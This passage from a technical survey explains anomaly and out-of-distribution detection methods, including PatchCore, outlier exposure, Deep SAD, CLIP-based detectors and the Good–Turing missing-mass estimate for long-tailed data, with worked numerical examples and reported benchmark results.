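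*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes an implementation with 784 patches per picture. A typical product has 200 to 300 training pictures, which give about 200,000 patch vectors. To shrink the memory bank, the algorithm repeatedly keeps the patch furthest from those already kept. If the patches were the numbers 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 5.0 and 5.1 and the algorithm started with 1.0, it would add 5.1 next. Every patch would then be within 0.2 of a stored one.

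This rule favours unusual patches. If one training picture contains an unnoticed scratch, the scratch is likely to stay in the memory, and the detector will accept similar scratches later.

Taking the maximum patch distance keeps small defects visible in the score. If normal patches have a distance of 1 and a scratch covers three patches with a distance of 10, the average over 784 patches rises only to 1.03, while the maximum rises to 10. But the maximum also makes the score sensitive to a single bad comparison. *AnomalousPatchCore* (2024) describes the standard version, which uses the distance to the closest stored patch. The 2026 implementation averages the distances to the nine closest.

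PatchCore's memory does not record where in an image a patch came from. If a worker fits a correct screw in the wrong place, each patch may still resemble a normal one, so PatchCore can miss the mistake.

### Features learned without class labels

When a user has normal pictures but no class labels or suitable pretrained network, a new network can learn features from a task that needs no labels, such as recognising how a picture has been altered. The detector that did better than the two-stage autoencoder on CIFAR-100 learned its features this way.

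In a simple version, the computer rotates each normal picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trains the network to name the angle. To tell an upright cat from an upside-down one, the network needs features for heads, legs and their arrangement. The novelty score is the average surprise at the correct angle:

z(x) = −¼ Σᵣ log p(r | x rotated by r).

If the network gives the correct angle a probability of 0.9 each time, the score is 0.11, and if it gives 0.4, the score is 0.92. The method fails on a round metal washer, which looks the same at every angle, so normal and defective washers may both score near the chance level of 1.39. A dog among cats is also hard to detect, because features that find a cat's head and legs may work on a dog too.

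Contrastive training makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. It then trains the network to give copies of the same picture similar features and copies of different pictures dissimilar ones. For one pair, the loss is

−log [e^(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ)],

where s⁺ is the similarity between the two copies, the sum covers that pair and the comparisons with other pictures, and τ sets how strongly differences count. Suppose τ is 0.5, the matching copies have a similarity of 0.9, and comparisons with two other pictures give 0.1. The loss is then 0.34. If the network maps every picture to the same point, the loss rises to log 3, or 1.10. Contrastive training therefore penalises the collapse that threatens Deep SVDD.

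The choice of alterations determines which anomalies the detector can find. A network that learns to treat two differently coloured copies as the same picture will tend to ignore colour, which helps it recognise cats but makes it worse at finding discoloured parts. The loss also pushes the features of different normal pictures apart, although a one-class detector works better when they are close together. One remedy is to treat rotated copies as different pictures, so that the network also learns what an upright normal picture looks like.

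### What a classifier has no reason to learn

A classifier needs only the features that separate its own classes, so one trained to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks needn't learn any that distinguish cats from dogs. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on these three CIFAR-10 classes, and it classified 95% of test pictures correctly. But when they used the Mahalanobis distance between features to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'.

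Output scores can fail for the same reason. In another test, a small network trained only on cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly indistinguishable from its confidence in real trucks.

Li and colleagues estimated how common this problem is in larger networks by training a linear classifier on the features of both normal and OOD pictures and testing it on new ones. They call it an oracle because a real detector would not have OOD examples to train on. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as irreducible error that no method using those features can remove.

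This estimate is useful but not a strict limit, because a linear classifier can separate two groups only with a flat boundary. If normal features formed a ball and anomalous ones a shell around it, the oracle would do little better than chance, while distance from the centre would separate them perfectly.

Even when the right features are present, a detector may not use them. Li and colleagues combined normal and OOD features and kept only the principal components that gave the highest Mahalanobis AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average across four ImageNet networks. But the best components depended on the anomalies. For one network, keeping the 32 that worked best on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's standard 1,000, worsened detection of textures and of plant and animal photographs. The selection also requires OOD examples, so a user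 with only normal data cannot make it.

Another problem with output scores is that they measure uncertainty about the label. Many normal ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, like the cat on the truck. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, output scores had an AUROC of about 0.6. The opposite error occurred with pictures of striped textures, which got confident labels and were detected at close to chance.

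One test of output scores used 14 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet and three sets of out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution pictures, the softmax score wrongly accepted an average of 66.5% of the OOD pictures (its FPR95). The averages for energy, entropy and the largest logit were also above 60%.

A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had similar trouble, with an FPR95 of about 95% on sentence pairs drawn from image captions and 83% to 88% on pairs adapted from a question-answering set. The caption result is less damaging than it looks because the captions come from a different source but pose the same task, so a user might well want the model to answer rather than flag them as unfamiliar.

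### Hybrids, ensembles and scale

Combining feature scores and output scores should help if they fail on different inputs, though no combination can recover a distinction that is missing from the features. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis and softmax scores on a common scale and added them. This improved detection of textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on plants and animals. A more elaborate hybrid called ViM was also inconsistent.

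An ensemble of several networks offers a different signal, disagreement. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement.

An ensemble can separate a picture that is ambiguous between two known classes from one that its networks have not learned to handle, by measuring how much the networks disagree. Suppose two networks give a picture probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's output has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits come from disagreement. If both networks output (0.5, 0.5), the entropy of the average is again 1 bit, but none of it comes from disagreement.

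Li and colleagues object that disagreement among an ensemble's members shrinks as normal data accumulate, although out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs remain just as OOD. They tested this with a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, estimating the uncertainty in its final layer while keeping its ResNet-18 features fixed. With more training data, the uncertainty fell and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single model. This is a weak test of full ensembles, because every plausible final layer used the same features. Separately trained networks can learn different features from the same normal data, so they may continue to disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

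Larger networks and broader training help more reliably. The largest network in the comparison, ViT-G/14, was trained on internet-scale data with DINOv2, a method that needs no labels. The softmax score's FPR95 was 56% with ViT-G/14 and 83% with ResNet-18 on ImageNet-OOD, and 48% and 71% respectively on textures. Even so, the oracle's irreducible error for ViT-G/14 on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and the best of six practical scores performed much worse than the oracle.

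Li and colleagues also compared 54 networks and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better detectors. Some of the best also had an advantage unrelated to accuracy, because they had been trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures. The supposedly unseen classes were therefore in their training data. This helps a user whose anomalies resemble those extra classes, but the networks' scores are weak evidence of how well they detect objects that are new to them.

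Li and colleagues conclude that these detectors measure the wrong thing, since neither an uncertain label nor an unusual feature vector means that an input comes from a different distribution. Normal data alone is not enough to determine whether it does, but a score can still be useful if it ranks the anomalies that occur in practice above the normal inputs. For example, PatchCore does not need to detect every possible departure from normal if a factory has tested it on the scratches, dents and stains that its machines produce. The pretrained network in Kim and Yoon's comparison detected house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.995. Neither the factory's test nor this score guarantees that the detector will catch other kinds of anomaly.

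### Missing familiar features

According to Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, output scores work because a classifier recognises a new kind of object mainly by the absence of familiar features, and less by the presence of new ones.

Suppose a cat's logit is the sum of three features: whiskers, pointed ears and slit pupils. A clear image of a cat activates them at 4, 3 and 3, for a logit of 10. An image of a teapot barely activates them and gets a logit of 1. A detector can flag the teapot by its low logit, even though the network has no feature for spouts or handles.

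The hypothesis predicts two kinds of error. If a curtain hides most of the cat's face, the cat logit may fall to 3 and cause a false alarm. If a teapot stands next to a fully visible cat, the logit stays near 10 and the detector misses the teapot.

Several experiments support the hypothesis. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, pictures of those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while pictures of the other four classes activated about six. Dietterich and Guyer also blurred the main object in photographs to find which features depended on it. Most of the drop in the largest logit for unfamiliar objects came from weaker activation of features that normally respond to familiar ones. Blurring the familiar objects lowered the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540, as the prediction about hidden objects suggests. But the blur left the objects' outlines intact, so the test could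 miss features that respond only to shape.

If the hypothesis is right, a network with a wider range of features should detect more novel inputs. Adding 80 other classes to the training of a ten-class CIFAR-100 network raised the AUROC for ten unseen classes from 0.757 to 0.886. The unseen classes still activated fewer features than the known ones, so the score still depended on the absence of features.

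The hypothesis also explains why similar classes are hard to separate. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new classes that a network confidently mistakes for known ones because they look similar. A dog with whiskers and pointed ears has most of the features that raise the cat logit. PatchCore is less prone to this problem when its ImageNet features respond to the defect itself, such as the edge of a scratch. Its memory bank contains only normal patches, but its network learned its features from a far wider range of pictures.

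### When the training set is much of the web

Inputs unlike the training data are usually also outside the task for a small classifier, but the two categories can differ for a model trained on much of the web, as in the example of CLIP and the dog pictures. Conversely, a photograph of a new cat breed belongs to the task even if the training data contained no pictures of that breed. Users rarely know exactly what was in the training data, so they cannot check whether a test input is new.

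Detectors built on such models therefore usually judge inputs according to the user's task. Lu and colleagues group them by whether they have no examples of normal data, a few examples, or a full training set. With no examples, the detector relies only on the class names.

*Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains how models like CLIP classify without training on the user's pictures. One network encodes the picture, another encodes each class name, and the model measures how similar the picture's encoding is to each name's. It divides these similarities by a constant τ and applies softmax to get probabilities over the names. If the highest probability is low, the detector marks the picture as out-of-distribution (OOD).

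This score has the same weakness as an ordinary softmax score. Suppose the user lists "cat" and "truck", and a picture of a dog has similarities of 0.22 and 0.12 to these names. With τ = 0.05, the probability of "cat" is 88%, and the dog looks normal. If the detector also compares the picture with "dog", and the similarity is 0.30, "dog" gets 81% of the probability and "cat" only 16%. The detector can then reject the picture because the best match is not one of the user's classes.

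Choosing which extra names to add is difficult. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a multimodal language model to propose them, with separate prompts for objects similar to the normal classes and for very different ones. This amounts to guessing the distribution of anomalies, the part of the likelihood ratio that normal data do not determine. The guess draws on the language model's extensive knowledge, but the detector may still miss an object that resembles none of the proposed names.

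A large model can also make mistakes on unusual inputs without flagging them. *OODBench* (2026) measured the accuracy of vision-language models on out-of-distribution (OOD) images. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 93% on in-distribution items, 58% on one OOD set and 42% on a harder one. A version of Gemini scored 88%, 52% and 35%. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini's accuracy rose to 92% on in-distribution items but was 50% on the easier OOD set. These figures show why a detector would be useful, but not whether the models could act as one.

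*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) tested language models as detectors of anomalies in text and found that none was best on all seven types of anomaly. GPT-4o-mini was 3.5% ahead of Claude on one type, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was 4.5% ahead of it on another. These models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the finding that it depends on the type of anomaly.

*LLM as Detector* (2026) uses a language model to write a detector for tabular data. The model receives information about normal rows and produces an executable formula that should score anomalies higher. The model needs no fine-tuning, and an engineer can read the formula before using it.

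### Language-model features for other data

Some researchers use a language model only to compute features, even for data that contain no language. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption*, tested this on sensor and server readings from four datasets. They converted each time step into one input token, passed the sequence through a language model, compressed the features with PCA and scored them with an isolation forest.

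Features from all four language models worked better than the raw readings. The researchers then replaced the trained weights with random ones and repeated the test. The average AUROCs over the four datasets were as follows:

| Language model | Pretrained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.572 | 0.601 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.594 | 0.601 |
| Phi-3 | 0.564 | 0.597 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion weights) | 0.615 | 0.600 |

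On average, training on language helped only Qwen2. Language models with random weights did better than a random linear projection or a small random network, so most of the benefit seems to come from the architecture. With the two better ways of converting readings into tokens, a Qwen2 with 7 billion weights scored 7 to 8 AUROC points below the smaller Qwen2. All these results are modest. AnomalyTransformer, a network designed for anomalies in time series and trained on each dataset, averaged about 0.73.

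A model trained on time series should have more relevant features. *THEMIS* (Lorik, Sarveswaran and colleagues, 2025) uses Chronos, a forecasting model trained on about 55 collections of time series. It computes Chronos features for each moment in a series, measures how similar the moments are, and flags those that fit the main pattern badly. The paper reports the best result to date on a set of spacecraft readings and competitive results on two other datasets.

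Hermary and colleagues, however, found that features from a newer version of Chronos did worse than those from the language models. The two studies are hard to compare, because Lorik and colleagues used one sensor channel at a time and a different detector. Results from both still favour Chronos's features over its forecast errors. On one water-treatment dataset, Hermary and colleagues found that using features instead of forecast errors raised AUROC by more than 40 points on average.

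### Keeping a language model to its task

A company that deploys a language model for one task may want it to reject other requests, even ones it could answer. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) treats this as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, with the company's task as the normal data. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity with a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret.

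For each request, the detector records the ten most active features in every layer. It learns from in-scope requests alone how often a feature in one layer accompanies a feature in the next. If a "bank card" feature is usually followed by a "payment" feature, a request that activates "bank card" and then "poetry" gets a high anomaly score. An early version only checked whether combinations had occurred before. Its average AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.92 when it used pairs of features from adjacent layers instead of single features.

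Requests that differed in both subject and style were much easier to detect than requests that differed only in intent. On three datasets where only the intent differed, the method was competitive with a likelihood ratio between the original model and a copy fine-tuned on the task. On a fourth, CLINC150, its performance dropped sharply with the smaller of two Gemma 2 models. CLINC150 divides requests into 150 narrow intents, and Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the drop to features too coarse to distinguish many of them.

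## Training with known, borrowed or synthetic anomalies

Normal data contain no information about the density of anomalies, which is one half of the likelihood ratio. Engineers can try to fill this gap with examples that stand in for anomalies, such as a few real faults, a large unrelated dataset or artificial defects. If these examples resemble the anomalies that later occur, they guide the detector better than assuming that anomalies are equally likely everywhere. Ruff and colleagues suggest that this can help with the typical failure modes of industrial machines and with known medical disorders. They also warn that labelled anomalies rarely represent every possible anomaly, since anything that is not normal counts as one. The most important test is therefore whether the extra examples help the detector recognise kinds of anomaly that the engineer did not supply.

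### A few labelled anomalies

Labelled anomalies often accumulate while a detector is in use, as people investigate its alarms and record which were real. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extended Deep SVDD to use such labels. Their method, Deep SAD, trains a network φ on n unlabelled examples xᵢ, most of them normal, and m labelled examples x̃ⱼ. It minimises

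(1/(n+m)) [Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + η Σ (‖φ(x̃ⱼ) − c‖²)^ỹⱼ]

plus weight decay. The label ỹⱼ is +1 for a normal example and −1 for an anomaly, and η sets how heavily the labelled examples count. Unlabelled and normal examples pay for their squared distance from the centre c, as in Deep SVDD. For an anomaly, the exponent of −1 inverts the cost. An anomaly at a squared distance of 0.1 costs 10, while one at a squared distance of 4 costs only 0.25, so training pushes anomalies outwards.

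Subtracting the squared distance instead would let the network lower its loss without limit by mapping anomalies ever further from c, and training diverged when the researchers tried it. The inverse cannot fall below zero. It also strongly penalises complete collapse, because an anomaly mapped onto c would produce an enormous loss.

An ordinary classifier assumes that similar inputs belong to the same class and that members of a class resemble one another. The second assumption is reasonable for healthy pumps but not for anomalies, since a worn bearing and a stall have little in common. Deep SAD requires only that labelled anomalies be mapped far from the centre c, in any direction. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection for Finding Fraud in the Futures Market* (2023) describes a natural use for it at the TMX derivatives exchange, which already had a detector similar to Deep SVDD and a small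 set of labelled frauds.

### Outlier exposure

For photographs and text, examples of something else are almost free. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to be uncertain about a borrowed dataset unrelated to their classes. For a normal example x with class y and a borrowed example x′, the loss is

−log p_y(x) − (λ/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′),

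where K is the number of classes and λ sets the weight of the borrowed data. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With three classes, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for a borrowed picture cost 3.08 before weighting, while equal probabilities cost 1.10. After training, the ordinary softmax score should pick out unfamiliar inputs more reliably.

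Small photographs from the web served as the borrowed data for the house-number and CIFAR classifiers. A larger version of ImageNet served for a classifier of scenes, and sentences from Wikipedia served for text. The anomalies in the tests came from other datasets. The average AUROCs were as follows:

| Normal data | Softmax score | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.980 | 1.000 |
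| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Film reviews | 0.616 | 0.893 |

Borrowed data can help even when they look unlike the anomalies. Training with photographs of natural scenes as outliers cut the house-number classifier's false alarm rate from 11.4% to 0.3% when it had to catch 95% of a set of icons and emojis. Outlier exposure also raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758 for a density model that had given them a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs.

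These results are the best evidence that training on some kinds of anomaly can help a detector recognise others, though the test is less strict than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues removed pictures from the borrowed data that also appeared in the CIFAR sets, but such a broad collection probably contains other pictures of many of the same kinds of object.

The variety of the borrowed anomalies mattered more than their quantity. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when trained with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as anomalies. A CIFAR-10 classifier had an average AUPRC of 78.5% with ten borrowed classes from CIFAR-100 and 85.1% with thirty, and adding more classes barely helped. Reducing the number of web photographs to 50,000 made almost no difference.

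The borrowed data should also not be too easy to recognise. When the Wikipedia sentences were not prepared first, a text classifier could recognise them by superficial cues, and it became a weaker detector. But giving extra weight to the hardest borrowed images made an image detector slightly worse at catching plain noise, so difficult examples alone are not enough.

Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It improved detection on most test sets of unseen kinds of object, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the borrowed photographs. It also reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and by over 10% on shifted inputs, which show familiar classes under changed conditions such as fog or motion blur. A network trained to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of pictures may also do so for a truck in fog,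 which a user would usually want it to recognise.

The two studies disagree about how much outlier exposure reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight λ so that the effect was negligible, but both studies used 0.5 for images, so λ does not explain the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues only briefly fine-tuned most of their networks with borrowed data, while Li and colleagues trained with it for 100 passes. The borrowed images also differed. Evaluations of outlier exposure should therefore measure accuracy on shifted inputs as well as detection.

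### An extra "other" class

A classifier can also have an extra class for everything outside the known classes, with the borrowed examples as its training data. This gives the network a correct label for anomalies, which outlier exposure does not. But the network must then treat all anomalies as a single class.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus an extra class, "other", made up of cups and skyscrapers. They tested it on the remaining classes. It correctly put bottles and cans into "other", since they resemble cups. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. A feature that responds to fur, for instance, would be evidence for "porcupine", and nothing in training would have linked it to "other".

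Two kinds of object are a very poor sample of everything else, so this is a harsh test. A wider range would presumably help, as it did for outlier exposure. Even so, Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with a reject class detected anomalies less well than ordinary classifiers trained with outlier exposure. Li and colleagues think an extra class can work if its examples represent the anomalies that will occur. They consider this unrealistic for a self-driving car, because each anomaly may be different.

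### Synthetic anomalies

When no suitable dataset exists, an engineer can make anomalies by altering normal data, much as the push-and-pull autoencoder did. CutPaste, a method for finding industrial defects, cuts a patch out of a defect-free picture and pastes it elsewhere in it. A network learns to tell altered pictures from untouched ones, and a one-class detector then uses the features this network has learned. DRAEM blends pieces of unrelated texture into a picture. One network learns to restore the original, and another learns to mark the altered pixels by comparing the altered picture with the restored one.

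Both methods train a network to detect local irregularities, so they suit defects such as scratches and stains. They are less useful for detecting a missing screw if the empty space looks like an ordinary part of the surface.

Synthetic anomalies can also be too simple. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to normal pictures for outlier exposure, the classifier quickly memorised the noise and detected new anomalies no better than before. They also tried a generative adversarial network trained to produce images close to the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, these images raised the AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896, and adding real borrowed photographs raised it to 0.972.

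For tables of numbers, a model can train on entire synthetic datasets. Klüttermann, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *FoMo-X*, describe one such model, FoMo-0D. It receives a set of normal rows together with a new row and scores the new row in a single pass, without any training on the user's data. Its own training data came from a generator that works as follows:

1. Choose between 5 and 100 features and a mixture of one to five Gaussians.
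2. Draw normal points from the mixture and keep those within the region that should hold the central 90% of a component.
3. Increase the variance of some randomly chosen features, draw points from this wider mixture, and keep those outside the region as anomalies.

FoMo-0D was trained on many synthetic datasets to predict which points were anomalies. Users therefore don't have to choose a detector and its settings, which is hard without labelled anomalies. But anomalies in the synthetic data are points unusually far from a few Gaussian clusters, and real data may not fit that description. If healthy readings form a thin ring and faults fall in the empty middle, the model has to extrapolate from datasets that contained no rings. Klüttermann and colleagues add outputs for how severe an anomaly is and how uncertain the model is, but the model learns to produce these from the same generator's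 data.

### Bias towards the anomalies supplied

The clearest evidence on unseen kinds comes from Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*. They used small pictures of clothing, with 6,000 pictures of tops as the normal data. Deep SVDD trained on the tops alone. Deep SAD also received 600 labelled pictures of one kind of anomaly, or a mixture of two. They set each threshold for a false alarm rate of 5% and measured the share of each kind of anomaly that the detectors caught:

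| Anomaly | Deep SVDD | Deep SAD, shown shirts | Deep SAD, shown sneakers | Deep SAD, shown both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
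| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Training with labelled shirts made the detector far better at catching pullovers and coats but far worse at catching boots and sneakers. It now missed most of the boots it had caught before. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the average share caught across the eight kinds it had not seen rose only from 38% to 40%. A researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that the labels made little difference.

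Labelled sneakers did almost no harm. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the labelled anomalies resemble the normal data. Shirts look like tops, so the network has to change its features a lot to separate them, which disturbs its scores for everything else. Sneakers already look different, so they require less change. Training with both labelled shirts and labelled sneakers undid most of the harm, but the detector still caught only 5% of trousers, compared with 32% without any labels.

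The same pattern appeared with radio signals. Deep SVDD caught 99% of two wideband attacks on a mobile network but almost no narrowband ones. After training with one labelled narrowband attack, Deep SAD caught 93% of a different narrowband attack, but only 38% and 50% of the two wideband attacks. Other detectors in the study, including autoencoders trained to reconstruct labelled anomalies badly, gave broadly similar results.

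A classifier trained directly on a few anomalies can also learn to rely on an incidental property they share. In *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), a classifier trained with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.98. When the same type of classifier was trained only on blue anomalies, its AUROC on the full range of colours fell to 0.75 because it had learned to associate anomalies with blue and did not generalise to other colours.

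### Using known failures without losing the unknown ones

Known failures are still worth keeping, because some faults recur and a system can respond to them better if it can name them. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, point out that failure data is often easy to collect while training a robot. Their robot reads gauges in offices and industrial sites. Known failures include a partly hidden gauge or a view from too wide an angle. The anomalies were glare, shadows and blur, which were absent from training.

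One system uses two models to predict the next frame of a video, one trained on 14 videos of successful readings and the other on 14 videos of known failures. Each model rejects a video if its largest prediction error exceeds a threshold. The system labels a video a success if only the failure model rejects it, a known failure if only the success model rejects it, and an anomaly if both do.

When each threshold was set at the 90th percentile of the errors on separate calibration videos, the system labelled about 91% of each group correctly. The test had only 135 videos, and this was the best of the three settings compared. At the 95th percentile, the system recognised only 77% of the anomalies.

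The failure model caught no anomalies that the success model had missed. Requiring both models to reject a video lowered the share recognised as anomalies from 87% to 77% at the higher threshold. The remaining videos in that gap were classified as known failures, so the robot still detected a problem but might choose the wrong remedy. It returns later to a gauge recorded as a known failure, but zooms in if the view is unfamiliar and blurry. The failure model therefore helps the robot choose a response, while detecting anomalies depends on the model trained only on successes.

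Because the two kinds of detector catch different anomalies, an engineer could keep the one-class detector intact and run a supervised detector beside it, raising an alarm if either flags an input. In the clothing results, Deep SVDD catches 92% of boots, and Deep SAD trained with shirts catches 90% of pullovers. Together they would catch at least those shares, with a combined false alarm rate of at most 10%. To guarantee at most 5%, the engineer could allow each detector 2.5%, but each would then catch somewhat fewer anomalies.

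The second detector is worth its false alarms when known faults recur and the one-class detector often misses them, as it missed the pullovers. If the known faults cover practically everything that can go wrong, an ordinary classifier is enough. An engineer can test whether it is safe to train the one-class detector itself on labelled faults by leaving out one kind of fault at a time, then comparing how often the detector catches that kind when trained with the other labelled faults and when trained with none.

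## Long-tailed data: rare classes and classes missing from training

Normal data have gaps that nobody chose, unlike the gap an engineer creates by deliberately leaving one kind of fault out of training. Suppose a wildlife camera has taken 100,000 pictures in a forest. Most show deer, foxes and other common animals, and a few show species that pass the camera once in several years. Some species that live in the forest appear in none of the pictures. Such data follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few head classes are common and many tail classes are rare.

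### How much a long tail leaves out

If a class has frequency q, the probability that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − q)^n. Suppose the forest has 1,000 rare species, each appearing in one picture in 100,000. With n = 100,000, each species is absent with probability 0.99999^100,000, or 0.368, so about 368 of them are missing from the training data. Each missing species is very unlikely to appear in the next picture, but together they make up about 0.37% of future pictures, or 3,700 in every million.

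This total probability is called the missing mass, and an engineer can estimate it from the classes that appeared exactly once. I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N₁ of the n recorded events are the only ones of their class, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is N₁/n. For example, if 300 of 10,000 recorded events belong to classes seen once, about 3% of future events should belong to unseen classes.

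This works because an event picked at random from the 10,000 is in almost the same position as the next event to arrive. Exactly 300 of the events have a type that does not occur among the other 9,999, so the picked event has a 3% chance of being new compared with the rest. The expected missing mass is Σ q(1 − q)^n, and the expected value of N₁/n is Σ q(1 − q)^(n−1), which differs by only one sample. In the forest, about 368 of the rare species appear exactly once, so the estimate is 0.37%, which matches the direct calculation.

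The estimate assumes that events are independent, come from one unchanging distribution, and have correctly labelled types. A lynx that sleeps in front of the camera for an hour may appear in 50 pictures, which makes its species look well covered although the pictures show only one animal. If the training pictures come from summer and the future ones from winter, the estimate does not apply. The estimate also depends on how finely someone divides the types. A log that records only "bird" will contain fewer types seen once than a log that names each species. The estimate gives only a total, so it cannot show which types are missing or how much harm they could do.

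More data helps quickly if the rare classes are all about equally rare, but slowly if the tail is heavy, meaning that there are always many more classes that are rarer still. The table compares the forest with two heavy tails, each with infinitely many classes, where the frequency of the i-th class is proportional to 1/i² or to 1/i^1.25.

| Samples | Missing mass, 1,000 classes at 1 in 100,000 | Missing mass, frequencies ∝ 1/i² | Missing mass, frequencies ∝ 1/i^1.25 |
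|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.37% | 0.22% | 10.8% |
| 1 million | 0.00005% | 0.07% | 6.8% |
| 10 million | practically 0 | 0.02% | 4.3% |

With frequencies proportional to 1/i², halving the missing mass takes four times as many samples. With 1/i^1.25, it takes 32 times as many.

### Rare or new?

Most novelty detectors tend to mistake rare classes in the training data for new kinds of input. Their scores usually measure, in some way, how sparse the training data is near an input, and the data is sparse near a class with four examples just as it is near a new kind of input.

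A nearest-neighbour detector can rate a rare known species as more anomalous than one absent from training. Suppose a detector scores each picture by its average distance to the ten nearest stored pictures (k = 10), and only four stored pictures show lynxes. Lynx pictures are at a distance of 1 from each other and 20 from pictures of other animals. The ten nearest neighbours of a new lynx picture are four lynxes and six other animals, so it scores (4 × 1 + 6 × 20)/10 = 12.4. A picture of a wolverine, which is absent from training, is at a distance of 12 from every stored picture and scores 12. Lowering k to 4 reduces the lynx's score to 1 but makes it easier for hidden anomalies to mask one another.

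A density model has the same weakness, as the example of the 1,000 dog breeds showed. If lynx pictures are 1,000 times rarer than deer pictures and equally varied, the score −log p(x) is higher by ln 1,000, or 6.9, at the centre of the lynx class than at the centre of the deer class. With one feature, a deer picture would have to lie 3.7 standard deviations from the average deer to score as high as a lynx picture at the centre of its class. This problem may not be visible in the overall false alarm rate, because if the tail classes make up 3% of normal inputs, a detector can reject all of them and still keep that rate below 5%.

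A single Gaussian makes detection worse for rare classes because it gives them no centre of their own. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) tested one on CLIP's features for image captions. Its likelihood separated captions about common concepts from captions about rare ones with an AUROC above 0.78, although all the captions were valid. In a test on images, the Gaussian had an FPR95 of 68% with all the normal images and 75% with only the tail images as normal data, compared with 48% and 33% for a mixture model with many centres.

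When some classes are much rarer than others, a detector can flag a rare known class as novel and accept a novel input as a common class. Suppose foxes are 100 times as common as lynxes in the training data, and the classifier multiplies how well a picture fits each class by how common that class is. A lynx picture that fits "lynx" 50 times better than "fox" gets a probability of 50/(50 + 100), or 33%, for "lynx" and 67% for "fox". Because the top probability is only 67%, a detector that uses the softmax score may flag the lynx. An unfamiliar animal that fits both classes equally badly gets a probability of 100/101, or 99%, for "fox", so the detector accepts it.

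Logit adjustment, a standard correction for long-tailed data, removes the effect of class frequency by subtracting the logarithm of each class's frequency from its logit. This fixes both errors in the example: the lynx picture now gets 98% for "lynx", and the unfamiliar animal gets 50% for each class. In practice, however, the factor of 50 is estimated from a handful of pictures, and no adjustment can supply information missing from them.

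*MARVEL* (2026), a paper on medical images, argues that methods that tie detection to classification confuse scarce data with novel data. Its method therefore trains a separate part of the network only to distinguish normal images from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones.

### What the long tail costs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, were the first to show how badly existing detectors cope with long-tailed data. They trained six detectors on the ordinary CIFAR-10 and on a long-tailed version, CIFAR10-LT. The long-tailed version has 5,000 pictures of aeroplanes, fewer of each following class in alphabetical order, and 50 of trucks, so its imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, is 100.

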